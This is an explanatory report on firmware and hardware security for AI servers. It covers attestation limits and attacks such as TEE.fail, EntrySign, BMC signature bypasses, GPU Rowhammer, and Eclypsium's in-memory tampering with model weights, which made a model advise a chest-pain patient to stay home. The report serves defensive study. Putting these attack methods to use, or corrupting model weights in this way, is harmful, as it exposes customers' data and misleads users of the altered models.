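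Even with encryption, the host can learn something about the work. Gu and colleagues recorded the commands between the driver and the GSP on an H100 and found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents but leaves most of the surrounding information readable. The host can follow the status of commands and could reorder, repeat or drop them by changing some of the unprotected fields. The researchers also timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that large ones took noticeably longer, which could reveal their size. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended also encrypting the surrounding information.

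### Why the CPU and GPU need a joint check

Intel's documentation states that a GPU on its own "is not a complete TEE" (trusted execution environment, the protected area that confidential computing creates). The customer's model and prompts pass through the virtual machine before they reach the GPU, and the driver in that virtual machine holds the keys for the encrypted connection. If the CPU isn't protecting the virtual machine, the host can read the data or take the keys, however secure the GPU is.

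The verifier for the GPU often runs inside that same virtual machine, so a remote customer also needs proof that the verifier is genuine. The CPU supplies this proof in its own attestation report, called a quote, which contains a measurement of the software loaded when the virtual machine started. But the quote doesn't show whether the attached GPU is genuine or in confidential mode.

Intel's Trust Authority service combines the two checks. A program in the virtual machine collects a quote from the CPU and reports from up to eight GPUs. Trust Authority verifies the quote itself and sends the GPU reports to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). It then puts both results into one signed statement, which the customer can demand before releasing a secret such as the key to a model's weights.

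Intel's service confirms that NVIDIA signed the GPU result, but it normally doesn't independently check whether the GPU's firmware is acceptable. NVIDIA doesn't check Intel's work either.

### What an operator can check alone

NVIDIA provides three services for attestation: NRAS, the store of reference files, and the service that reports whether certificates have been revoked. An operator who doesn't want to depend on NRAS can run the verifier locally. But Intel's local version still gets the reference files and revocation status from NVIDIA, according to Intel's documentation. Running the verifier locally mainly protects against an NRAS outage, when the ordinary version of Intel's service returns an error instead of a result. That could delay a customer's work.

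With a trusted copy of NVIDIA's root certificate and some saved reference files, an operator could do a good deal without contacting NVIDIA:

- generate the nonce and confirm that the report contains it;
- check the signatures on the report, the certificates and the reference files;
- compare the measurements with the reference values;
- compare the GPU with others of the same model and version;
- keep old reports and investigate any unexplained change.

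However, an operator who is offline can't learn of new revocations. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate in April, a response saved in March will still list it as good.

The more serious limit is that a matching hash shows only that a GPU is running NVIDIA's approved firmware, not what that firmware does. Because most of the source code is secret, outsiders can't build their own copy and compare its hash. If an intruder at NVIDIA, or a government with power over it, got a backdoor into an official release, NVIDIA would sign the firmware and publish matching reference values, and every GPU that ran it would pass attestation. Attestation is therefore of little use to a customer who distrusts NVIDIA.

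Comparing reports from many GPUs would help against a backdoor shipped to only one buyer. If that buyer's GPUs had measurements that appeared nowhere else, the buyer would have a reason to ask NVIDIA for an explanation. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor shipped to every customer.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that let them forge the CPU's half of a joint attestation. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the work, reports that the equipment, much of it second-hand, cost under $1,000. An earlier project had reported about $170,000 for a comparable set-up. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a dishonest data-centre operator would have.

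The researchers placed a small device between a server's main memory and the rest of the machine, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. They could not decrypt it directly, but server CPUs from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, which means that writing the same data to the same location twice produces the same encrypted data. The researchers worked out a secret key by watching for repeated patterns while the CPU used it.

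Intel's earlier memory protection for personal computers used stronger encryption, whose output changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

The researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as trustworthy. This key certifies the keys that sign a CPU's quotes, so an attacker who has it can certify their own signing key and produce quotes for virtual machines that have no protection. On AMD machines, the researchers recovered signing keys from a widely used encryption program running inside a confidential virtual machine. This breaks the program's secrecy but is not the same as stealing AMD's attestation key.

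The researchers took a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer and presented it with a forged Intel quote, so they did not need to break the GPU. The nonce didn't prevent this, because it shows only that some genuine GPU responded recently, not that the GPU is attached to the customer's virtual machine. Software inside the virtual machine is supposed to establish that connection, and the CPU's quote is the evidence that this software hasn't been tampered with. If the quote is forged, the GPU's report proves very little about where the customer's data is going.

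Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. A user of the chat interface would have wrongly believed that the operator couldn't read the prompts.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that Intel's protections do not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA also acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider, but does not appear to have published a similar advisory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

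The Intel and AMD position is consistent with their technical documents, but it weakens the usual case for confidential computing. Gu and colleagues say NVIDIA's design assumes an adversary who may have physical access to the host and its memory. NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers for that part of the protection. A customer is still protected against an intruder who has taken over the host remotely and an administrator who can't open the machine, but much less so against an operator willing to tamper with the hardware.

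How much this matters depends on who has the server. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. Some blockchain networks accept any machine that passes attestation, even one in a stranger's home. The same problem would affect location checks built on attestation, since the holder of a smuggled chip has plenty of time to tamper with it.

### Related attacks and possible fixes

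TEE.fail followed two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, disclosed a few weeks earlier. Both worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Battering RAM's device not only listens but also makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets the attacker get at data that the CPU was supposed to keep separate. Deterministic encryption is also a major reason this attack works.

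Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current CPUs. A full repair therefore needs new hardware, and the researchers expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They suggest that customers accept only servers known to be in secure premises, or even keep a list of individual approved CPUs. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations formally endorse machines, so that a customer can check who is responsible for a server as well as what it is running. Either approach could exclude a server in a stranger's house, but the customer would then have to trust an organisation to guard the building, and confidential computing was meant to reduce that kind of trust.

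*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes an attack that guards would not stop, because it uses software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server CPUs, a generation introduced in 2021. The attack exploits one flaw to run the attacker's code on the CPU's security processor, and others to read the secret through the circuit that controls the fuses. AMD derives each CPU's attestation keys from this secret and the firmware's version numbers. Anyone who has the secret can therefore calculate the key for fully patched firmware and use it to sign reports while the machine runs something else. Installing the patches later would not change the stolen secret.

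### How long a report stays true

Most measurements describe what the chip loaded when it started. A report signed today may contain hashes that the GPU computed six weeks ago. The GPU also records some settings and security events, but measuring all of its memory would be impractical because the contents change constantly. The CPU's quote has a similar limit, since its launch measurement doesn't cover programs installed in the virtual machine later.

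Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, writing for Intel and NVIDIA, say attestation can take place at launch and periodically afterwards, and leave the frequency to each customer's policy. A daily check would show whether NVIDIA had revoked a certificate or someone had restarted the GPU with different firmware since the day before. A customer who attests only at the start of a six-week training run would miss a revocation in the second week.

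The encrypted connection gives some protection between checks. Because a reset erases the session keys, an operator can't restart the GPU with other firmware and continue the same session. The driver would have to negotiate new keys, and the customer could require a new report first. The connection doesn't protect against an attack on firmware that is already running, because such an attack needs no reset.

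## How have these protections been broken?

Researchers have defeated the firmware protections in AI servers by exploiting mistakes in signature checks, by taking over baseboard management controllers (BMCs) through ordinary software bugs, and by changing the contents of memory after a machine had started correctly. Leaked signing keys and TEE.fail, the attack on CPU memory encryption, have also undermined these protections. Most of these attacks have been shown only in the laboratory, but attackers have used one flaw in BMC software against real servers. The cases mainly involve the host CPU, the BMC or the GPU's memory. No attack that defeats the signature check in NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs is widely known, but that code is secret, which makes flaws harder for outsiders to find.

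### Faulty signature checks: AMD's microcode

Many AI servers use AMD host CPUs, which are meant to accept only microcode signed by AMD. In February 2025 a team at Google disclosed EntrySign, a flaw that let them write their own microcode and have AMD's chips accept it.

AMD had chosen the wrong kind of hash function, AES-CMAC. A signature check is safe only if nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. AES-CMAC was designed to let two parties who share a secret key tell whether anyone has altered a message, but anyone who knows the key can construct a second message that gives the same result. Google identified this as the root cause in an explanation that a contributor quoted on the Openwall (2025) security mailing list that March.

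As a simplified example, suppose a file's "hash" is the last two digits of the sum of its numbers. The genuine file contains 17, 40 and 25, so its hash is 82. An attacker who wants to substitute a file containing 90 and 3 can add 89 at the end, which brings the total to 182 and the hash to 82. The vendor's signature on 82 is then valid for both files. AES-CMAC is far more complicated than addition, but someone with the key can make a similar adjustment.

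Every CPU needs the key to run the check, so AMD could not have relied on keeping it secret. The key was also already public. According to TechSpot, AMD had used an example key from NIST's documentation since the first Zen generation.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs administrator rights on the host and the ability to run code in its operating system's kernel. The altered microcode disappears when the machine loses power, so the attacker must reload it after each start. Google's team demonstrated the flaw by making the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, which would make encryption keys generated from its output easy to guess.

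An administrator can already read almost everything on an ordinary server, so EntrySign adds little to their power there. It does more damage to confidential computing, which is supposed to keep data from the administrator. Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161* lists a loss of secrecy and integrity for virtual machines that AMD's SEV-SNP protects. A dishonest cloud operator might therefore be able to read a customer's model weights on their way to the GPU. TEE.fail, disclosed later in 2025, also broke the CPU's half of the protection, but it required someone to open the server, while EntrySign needs only software.

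AMD prepared fixes in December 2024, before the disclosure. The fixes covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, according to Google's advisory in an earlier Openwall (2025) thread. One contributor there complained that AMD had been "really excruciating to deal with" and had only just let them see the patch. AMD later added Zen 5 chips, including server models, to the affected list, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*.

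AMD can't remove the faulty check from chips already sold because it is in read-only memory. The fix is itself a microcode update that replaces the check with one using a sound hash function. The machine has to load this update early each time it starts, before an attacker can load anything else. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) therefore warns owners that updating the operating system is not enough and that they need new boot firmware from the computer's manufacturer.

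AMD also made attestation reports show whether a host has the fix, so a customer can refuse to use an unpatched one. This gives less assurance on EPYC Milan CPUs, because the software attack on the CPU's root secret described earlier lets an attacker forge a report showing fully patched firmware.

### Faulty signature checks: Supermicro's BMC firmware

Supermicro's BMCs check the signature on a firmware update before installing it. In January 2025 the company patched three flaws in its BMC firmware that NVIDIA's security researchers had reported. One of them, in the design of the signature check, could let an attacker install malicious firmware.

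Supermicro's baseboard management controller (BMC) uses a table to find the parts of an update file that the signature covers, and that table is in the file itself. Without breaking the cryptography, an attacker could supply a table that directed the BMC to hash a genuine piece of Supermicro's code. The BMC would find the signature valid and then install other code that it had not checked.

Supermicro's patch added restrictions on the table. In September, Ivanov (2025) reported that Binarly had found a way around them and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. The BMC's root of trust is supposed to catch altered firmware that the update check misses, but it had the same weakness, so the similar flaw defeated it too. The attacker's firmware could therefore survive restarts.

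Supermicro published a bulletin about both flaws in September 2025. But according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the fix for the flaw that defeated the root of trust was also incomplete. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) described a third round of flaws that January. An owner who had installed every patch promptly could have remained vulnerable for a year while believing the problem was solved.

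The attacker needs administrator access to the BMC, or must trick an administrator into installing the malicious file. A successful attacker gains complete control of the BMC and a way into the host's operating system, and from there can try to reach other machines. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the official record of the flaw that defeated the root of trust, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA knew of no exploitation and judged that it would not be easy to automate, but rated the flaw's technical impact as "total".

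### Weak management controllers

Even properly signed firmware can contain bugs that let an attacker take control of a BMC. AMI, whose test key caused the PKfail problem, also supplies BMC software called MegaRAC to many server makers. In March 2025, AMI disclosed a flaw that let attackers skip the login by falsifying information that MegaRAC used to identify requests from a trusted source.

An attacker who could reach the BMC over a network could exploit one flaw without a password or prior access to the server. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* reports that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0 and that ordinary network defences do little once someone controls a BMC.

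The firmware-security company Eclypsium found the flaw while examining AMI's fix for a similar bug from 2023. AMI issued patches in March. By then researchers had identified more than 1,000 servers with MegaRAC exposed to the internet, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*. Many other servers have MegaRAC on an internal network, where an intruder who has broken into another machine may be able to reach it.

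On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the fix or, if none was available, to stop using the product, as NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records. The listing shows that attackers are targeting BMCs outside the laboratory. CISA did not identify the attackers or say what they did with their access, so it is unclear from the listing whether they reached any AI servers.

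Patching BMCs takes longer than patching most software. AMI sends its fix to the server makers, which must adapt it for each product and test it. The owner then has to schedule the update, which may interrupt work on the server.

On NVIDIA's HGX platform, the board that holds the GPUs has its own management controller, the HGX Management Controller (HMC), which communicates with the server's BMC, monitors the GPUs and handles their firmware updates. In early 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the HMC on boards with eight Hopper GPUs. Someone with administrator access to the BMC could become an administrator on the HMC too. NVIDIA warned that the attacker might then be able to run code, tamper with data or put the GPUs out of service, and it released new firmware with a fix. The same advisory covered a weakness in the GPU's VBIOS that let an ordinary customer put a GPU into a faulty state.

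The HMC flaw is more serious on a server that also has a login flaw like AMI's. An attacker must control the BMC to exploit the HMC flaw, and the login flaw could give an outsider that control over the network, and so access to the GPU board, without a password. The GPUs should still reject any firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, so the attacker could only shut them down or perhaps roll back their firmware.

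NVIDIA's offensive security researchers, who attack products to find flaws before criminals do, found 18 vulnerabilities in widely used BMC firmware made by other companies and built nine working exploits. The exploits are stronger evidence of risk than the number of vulnerabilities, because many reported bugs can't be reached or are useless to an attacker. Operators can reduce the danger by keeping BMCs on a separate network, limiting who can log in and turning off old management services they don't need.

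### Changing a model after a verified start

Secure boot checks firmware as it loads, and a developer can check the hash of a model's file before using the model. Neither check covers later changes to the model in memory. In October 2026, Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA to demonstrate what an attacker could do with this gap on an NVIDIA computing platform.

Eclypsium's researchers altered a model's weights remotely while it was running. In one test, the changes made the model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. 何 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news site, in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, that the attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

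Small changes in a model's internal numbers can have large effects on a forecast. Suppose a model produces a score and converts it into a probability with the standard formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)). A score of −1.5 gives 18%. If altered weights raise the score by 2, to 0.5, the probability rises to 62%. The forecast would still look ordinary, so an analyst would have no reason to suspect tampering unless an untampered copy of the model gave a different figure.

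Eclypsium calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the model that the operator checked and the one producing the answers (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). The gap also affects a developer's hidden instructions to the model and any add-on weights that adapt it to a task. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) includes the company's example of a coding model that an attacker has nudged towards weak security checks or unsafe software components. Geller also reports that the host is the easiest target, because so many layers of its software can reach the model.

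*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), which retells CNN's story, explains that the attacker must first control either the BMC or a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. Certain protections must also be switched off. The attacker can then use the DPU to read and change code and data in the host's memory.

Hackers therefore could not do this to any chatbot they chose. CNN's headline, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), is accurate but leaves out these conditions. However, the AMI flaw shows that attackers do sometimes get control of BMCs.

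NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. The main protection is the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit in the host that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. If the operator has configured it well, a compromised network card can't read or change memory that belongs to other work. Eclypsium answered that the protection depends on how operators configure and use it. The two positions are compatible, because NVIDIA describes a properly configured server, while Eclypsium attacked one with some protections turned off. Neither company has shown how common servers with some protections turned off are in AI data centres.

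Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Eclypsium sells products that monitor and protect firmware, and ten months before the demonstration it announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA promoted a new security platform at about the same time. But two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible, according to Kalaycı. Eclypsium also briefed the NSA and CISA. The technical result is therefore more credible than any suggestion that AI operators are generally exposed to it.

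Confidential computing should make this attack much harder, because a compromised network card would have no direct access to unencrypted weights. But customers have to turn this protection on, and EntrySign and TEE.fail show that it can be broken.

An operator could also check the weights again while the model runs. Unlike most data in memory, weights stay the same while a trained model answers questions, so their hash should not change. NVIDIA's B200 can read its entire memory in a few hundredths of a second, though calculating the hash would take longer. The program doing the check would have to run somewhere the attacker couldn't reach, or the attacker could make it report the original hash. The check would also miss changes to instructions and other data that normally vary.

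### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Some attacks change a GPU's memory without using any software flaw. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows very rapidly, and the electrical disturbance can drain charge from neighbouring rows and turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Researchers have known about Rowhammer in CPU memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended it to the memory of a discrete NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000.

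Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto did that work, which produced the result Osborne cites, where one flipped bit ruined a model's accuracy. The bit was in a weight's exponent, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Computers store a weight as a number multiplied by a power of two, and the exponent sets that power. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 changes it to 32,768. A value that large can outweigh all the others in the calculation.

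Later attacks gained control of the whole machine. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. An ordinary program could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory. They used this access to copy encryption keys and a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition and similar models from as much as 80% to zero without changing their weights. They then corrupted the GPU driver's memory on the host and took over the operating system, even with the IOMMU on. This worked because the IOMMU had to let the GPU reach some of the driver's data, and the driver trusted that data.

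Two other groups published similar attacks. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes GeForge, which caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 graphics card and gave the attacker full control of the host.

NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the memory repair small errors. Many owners of these cards leave ECC off because it can slow the cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default. The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing notice on Rowhammer. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

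ECC stopped the early attacks because they caused so few errors. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a more intense memory access pattern that caused thousands of times as many errors.

| Attack | GPUs in the main tests | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Most serious result | Did it work with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | No |
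| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Control of the host | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host | Yes, on the A6000 |

The ECC on these cards appears to protect data in blocks of 16 bytes. It can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect, but not correct, two. Three wrong bits can produce the same pattern in the check bits as a single error elsewhere in the block. The ECC then flips a fourth bit, which was correct, and reports the data as error-free.

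GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000 with ECC on. Each error stops all work on the GPU until someone resets it. At a typical repair time of 0.3 hours, an attacker could keep the GPU out of service for about five and a half hours a day. GPUThor also used a triple-bit error to take over the host with the IOMMU on. Double-bit errors worked only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU shuts down the attacker's program within about 10 milliseconds. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

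GPUThor requires only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU, which a cloud customer sharing the GPU or a malicious program on a workstation would have. The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported the attack that month. The researchers suggest watching for sudden rises in corrected errors, but warn that the GPU's count of these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. They expect a lasting solution to need stronger error correction or better defences in the memory chips.

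All the GPUs that GPUThor affected are Ampere workstation GPUs with GDDR6 graphics memory. Cloud companies rent them out, but leading AI companies train their models on other accelerators, such as the A100, H100 and B200. These use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor in the same package. Lin, Qu and colleagues found no bit flips on the HBM GPUs they tested, nor on cards with GDDR6X or newer cards with GDDR6.

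This is good evidence that the published attacks don't work on data-centre accelerators, but weaker evidence that the accelerators are immune. Researchers increased the number of bit flips they could cause on the A6000 about 7,000-fold in little more than a year, as they learned how its defences worked. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations may be vulnerable, including Hopper and Blackwell. Newer HBM has extra error correction inside the memory chips, which repairs some flips before a researcher can see them. A test that finds no errors may therefore miss disturbances that a stronger attack could exploit.

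### Which failures would a better root of trust have stopped?

A better root of trust would have prevented EntrySign and the Supermicro flaws, because in both cases the signature check was wrong. AMD needed a standard hash function, and Supermicro needed a check that covered all the code the BMC would run. Both fixes were possible with existing techniques. The flaws lasted for years partly because few outsiders could examine the code, and the people who found them had to reverse-engineer closed systems.

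In the other cases, the main weakness was elsewhere:

| Failure | What a better root of trust could do | What else was needed |
|---|---|---|
| AMI's login flaw | Stop the intruder from installing unsigned firmware | A sound login check and faster patching |
| NVIDIA's HMC flaw | Keep unsigned firmware off the controller and the GPUs | Better separation between the BMC and the HMC |
| Eclypsium's demonstration | Block attackers who rely on altered BMC or DPU firmware | Limits on memory access, or confidential computing |
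| Rowhammer on GPUs | Nothing, since the attacker needs no altered firmware | Memory that resists disturbance, or stronger error correction |
| Leaked signing keys | Let the owner revoke the key | Safer storage and use of keys |
| TEE.fail | Nothing, since the attack reads encrypted memory traffic | Memory encryption that doesn't repeat itself |

Attestation would not have exposed most of these attacks either. A BMC with AMI's flaw was running approved firmware, and Eclypsium's demonstration altered the weights after the start-up measurements were taken.

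The AMI flaw is the only one of these controller and memory flaws that attackers are publicly known to have used. Even a perfect signature check would not have kept them out, but it could have made the break-in easier to repair. If a BMC accepts only signed firmware, its owner can install the patched version, restart, and be fairly confident that the intruder left no altered code behind. If the check is faulty, the intruder may have installed firmware that blocks the patch, as the malware in HPE's iLO did. The owner may then have to rewrite the memory chip directly or replace the board.

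## What are chip makers and AI companies doing?

AMD and Supermicro each designed their own signature check, and outsiders had to reverse-engineer closed systems to find the mistakes. Some of the largest chip makers and cloud companies are instead designing one root of trust together and publishing it, so anybody can build it into a chip or look for flaws. For firmware that stays secret, they have set up reviews by outside laboratories. AI developers buy or rent most of their accelerators, so they can use only what their suppliers offer, although several now design their own chips.

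### What Caliptra contains

Caliptra, the main shared design, came out of the Open Compute Project, a group in which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. According to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, confidential computing requires each chip to prove that it is trustworthy, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA defined a common way to do this. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* adds that Microsoft and Google had wanted different forms of root of trust. Without a shared design, a supplier selling to both might have had to build two.

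Caliptra is a block of circuits that a chip maker copies into a larger chip, such as a GPU or a storage controller. It contains a small processor, a boot ROM, cryptographic circuits and a store of keys that software can use but not read. The chip maker adds the memory, the fuses and a source of random noise. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of project slides, anyone may use the design for free or contribute to it. The four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

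CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, version 2.1, warns that when the root of trust is on a separate chip, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can put a device on the wires between it and the flash memory. The device can show the root of trust genuine firmware and give the processor something else. Caliptra avoids this weakness by putting the root of trust inside the processor's chip, where the wires are much harder to reach.

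### What Caliptra does at start-up

The original design, now called passive mode, works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, Caliptra and the chip's own boot ROM start together.
2. The chip's boot ROM waits for a ready signal and then gives Caliptra its firmware.
3. Caliptra's boot ROM checks the signatures on that firmware, measures it and starts it.
4. The chip's boot ROM fetches the chip's own first firmware, hashes it, sends the hash to Caliptra and runs the firmware.
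5. Each piece of firmware then does the same for the next.
6. When a verifier asks, Caliptra signs the measurements with a key that it derives by the DICE method.

In passive mode, Caliptra controls only whether its own firmware may run. The chip maker's secure boot has to check everything else, and Caliptra records whatever hashes it receives. If the maker's code had a flaw like Supermicro's, and hashed a genuine file but then ran a different one, Caliptra would sign the genuine file's hash and a remote customer would see nothing wrong. The specification's threat table includes false measurements from the rest of the chip but lists no mitigation for them.

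Caliptra's boot ROM can hold up to eight measurements before its main firmware is running. If the chip exceeds that limit, it must disable attestation until the next cold start, because the record would have a gap.

Version 2 adds subsystem mode, in which Caliptra controls the start-up of the whole chip. A second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit, runs the maker's own code. The boot ROMs of Caliptra and the control unit start together, but Caliptra gets its firmware first, from another component, typically one such as a BMC. Caliptra then checks a signed list of the chip's other firmware. Next, it must approve the control unit's firmware before the unit can run it. The control unit then fetches the remaining files and asks Caliptra to authorise each one. This gives Caliptra the verification role that it lacks in passive mode. The chip also doesn't need its own flash memory for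 this firmware, which removes one place where an intruder could hide malicious code.

The second version also adds the fuse controller, the life-cycle controller and quantum-resistant signatures to the shared design. Version 2.1, from October 2025, added a system that Microsoft developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm to manage the keys of self-encrypting storage drives. An AI developer could use such drives to store model weights. Version 2.2 is in development. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), it will let a chip receive its firmware over USB, and engineers from Google and the non-profit company lowRISC are extending the automated tests of its circuits.

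### What stays with the chip maker, and what has shipped

Caliptra's published source code determines only part of a finished chip's security. CHIPS Alliance leaves physical layout, protection against physical attack, factory testing and certification to the chip maker. It strongly recommends defences against attackers who disturb the power supply or measure electrical signals, but it can't supply them as source code because they depend on how the maker builds the chip. Attacks that open the chip's package are out of scope. Two chips with identical Caliptra source code could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist a thief with laboratory equipment.

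Caliptra has reached server-management chips. Design & Reuse's *PUFsecurity secures OCP SAFE approval for PUFrt semiconductor IP*, a supplier's press release from October 2026, mentions Caliptra products from ASPEED, a leading maker of BMC chips. Axiado, which also makes management chips, has demonstrated its version working with servers with AMD EPYC processors.

There is much less evidence on accelerators. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes Caliptra as the root of trust inside chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" but names no model. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and AMD's MI300 series each start from their maker's own security processor. No company appears to have publicly named a shipping AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all the processors, network chips and storage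 controllers they buy. Even if they do, it will take time to appear, because makers have to include Caliptra years before a chip goes on sale.

### OpenTitan and Titan

Google's data centres have relied for years on Titan, a separate security chip that Google began designing in 2014. lowRISC maintains OpenTitan, an open design that draws on that experience.

| | Caliptra | OpenTitan | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
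| Form | Block inside a larger chip | Separate chip, with a version for use inside larger chips | Separate chip on the board |
| Who can use it | Anyone | Anyone | Google |
| What is public | Hardware and firmware source | Hardware and firmware source | Descriptions of how it works |
| Known use | Server-management chips | Chromebooks | Google's servers and network equipment |

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks were on sale with OpenTitan chips made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton. Google expected to put OpenTitan into its data centres later that year. Some OpenTitan circuits are also going into Caliptra. According to the OpenTitan timeline, the chip company Rivos sent for manufacture a version of OpenTitan for use inside larger chips in October 2025.

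Google's Titan chip sits between a processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's boot firmware. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025), Titan tests its own memory and checks its own firmware while holding the processor in reset. It then reads the processor's boot firmware and verifies the signature. Titan lets the processor reach the flash and start only after this check succeeds. It also checks every later update before anyone can write it to the flash.

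Google Cloud describes Titan's check of boot firmware as a second defence if a CPU's own microcode check is faulty, as AMD's was. Titan would reject boot firmware if an attacker had added false microcode to it. It would not stop an administrator from loading microcode after the operating system had started, which is how Google's researchers exploited the AMD flaw, EntrySign.

Google also describes how it keeps factory workers away from the chips' secrets. A machine provisions each Titan chip in a locked room with four cameras and no people. The new chip generates its own secret and burns it into fuses, then sends only its public key to another Titan chip, called a Scribe, which signs the new chip's identity record for Google's database. The Scribe keeps its signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so a thief who unplugged it would not get the key. Google's servers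 later accept a machine only if its Titan chip matches a record in the database.

### How Titan protects machines with TPUs

Titan can guard the boot firmware of a CPU, a BMC or an accelerator. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes Titan's role in a service that runs Gemini models on personal data from phones. Google extended its hardware security system to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium. In this service, Titan anchors an attestation that covers a TPU machine from its first changeable code to its operating system. Google's internal systems compare the result with reference values. The two must match before the machine receives the credentials it needs to handle users' data. Administrators can't open a command line on the machine.

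The protection depends on Google checking its own machines. Google publishes hashes of the programs that handle the data, but in the first release outsiders could not inspect the attestation evidence. Google said it planned to allow this.

Google hired NCC Group, a British security company, to examine the service. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work. They spent 21 of those days reviewing the overall architecture, including the TPU platform. The more detailed reviews covered other parts, such as encryption between servers and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. The reviewers found that timing differences in the relay might reveal a user's identity in some circumstances. They excluded AMD's confidential-computing platform, which the service's CPU machines rely on, and they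 do not report a detailed review of TPU firmware.

They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but can't protect them against Google itself. An accelerator has to work on unencrypted data, so whoever designs and builds it could add a hidden way to copy that data out. Methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for modern AI models. The same reasoning applies to NVIDIA, AMD and any other chip maker.

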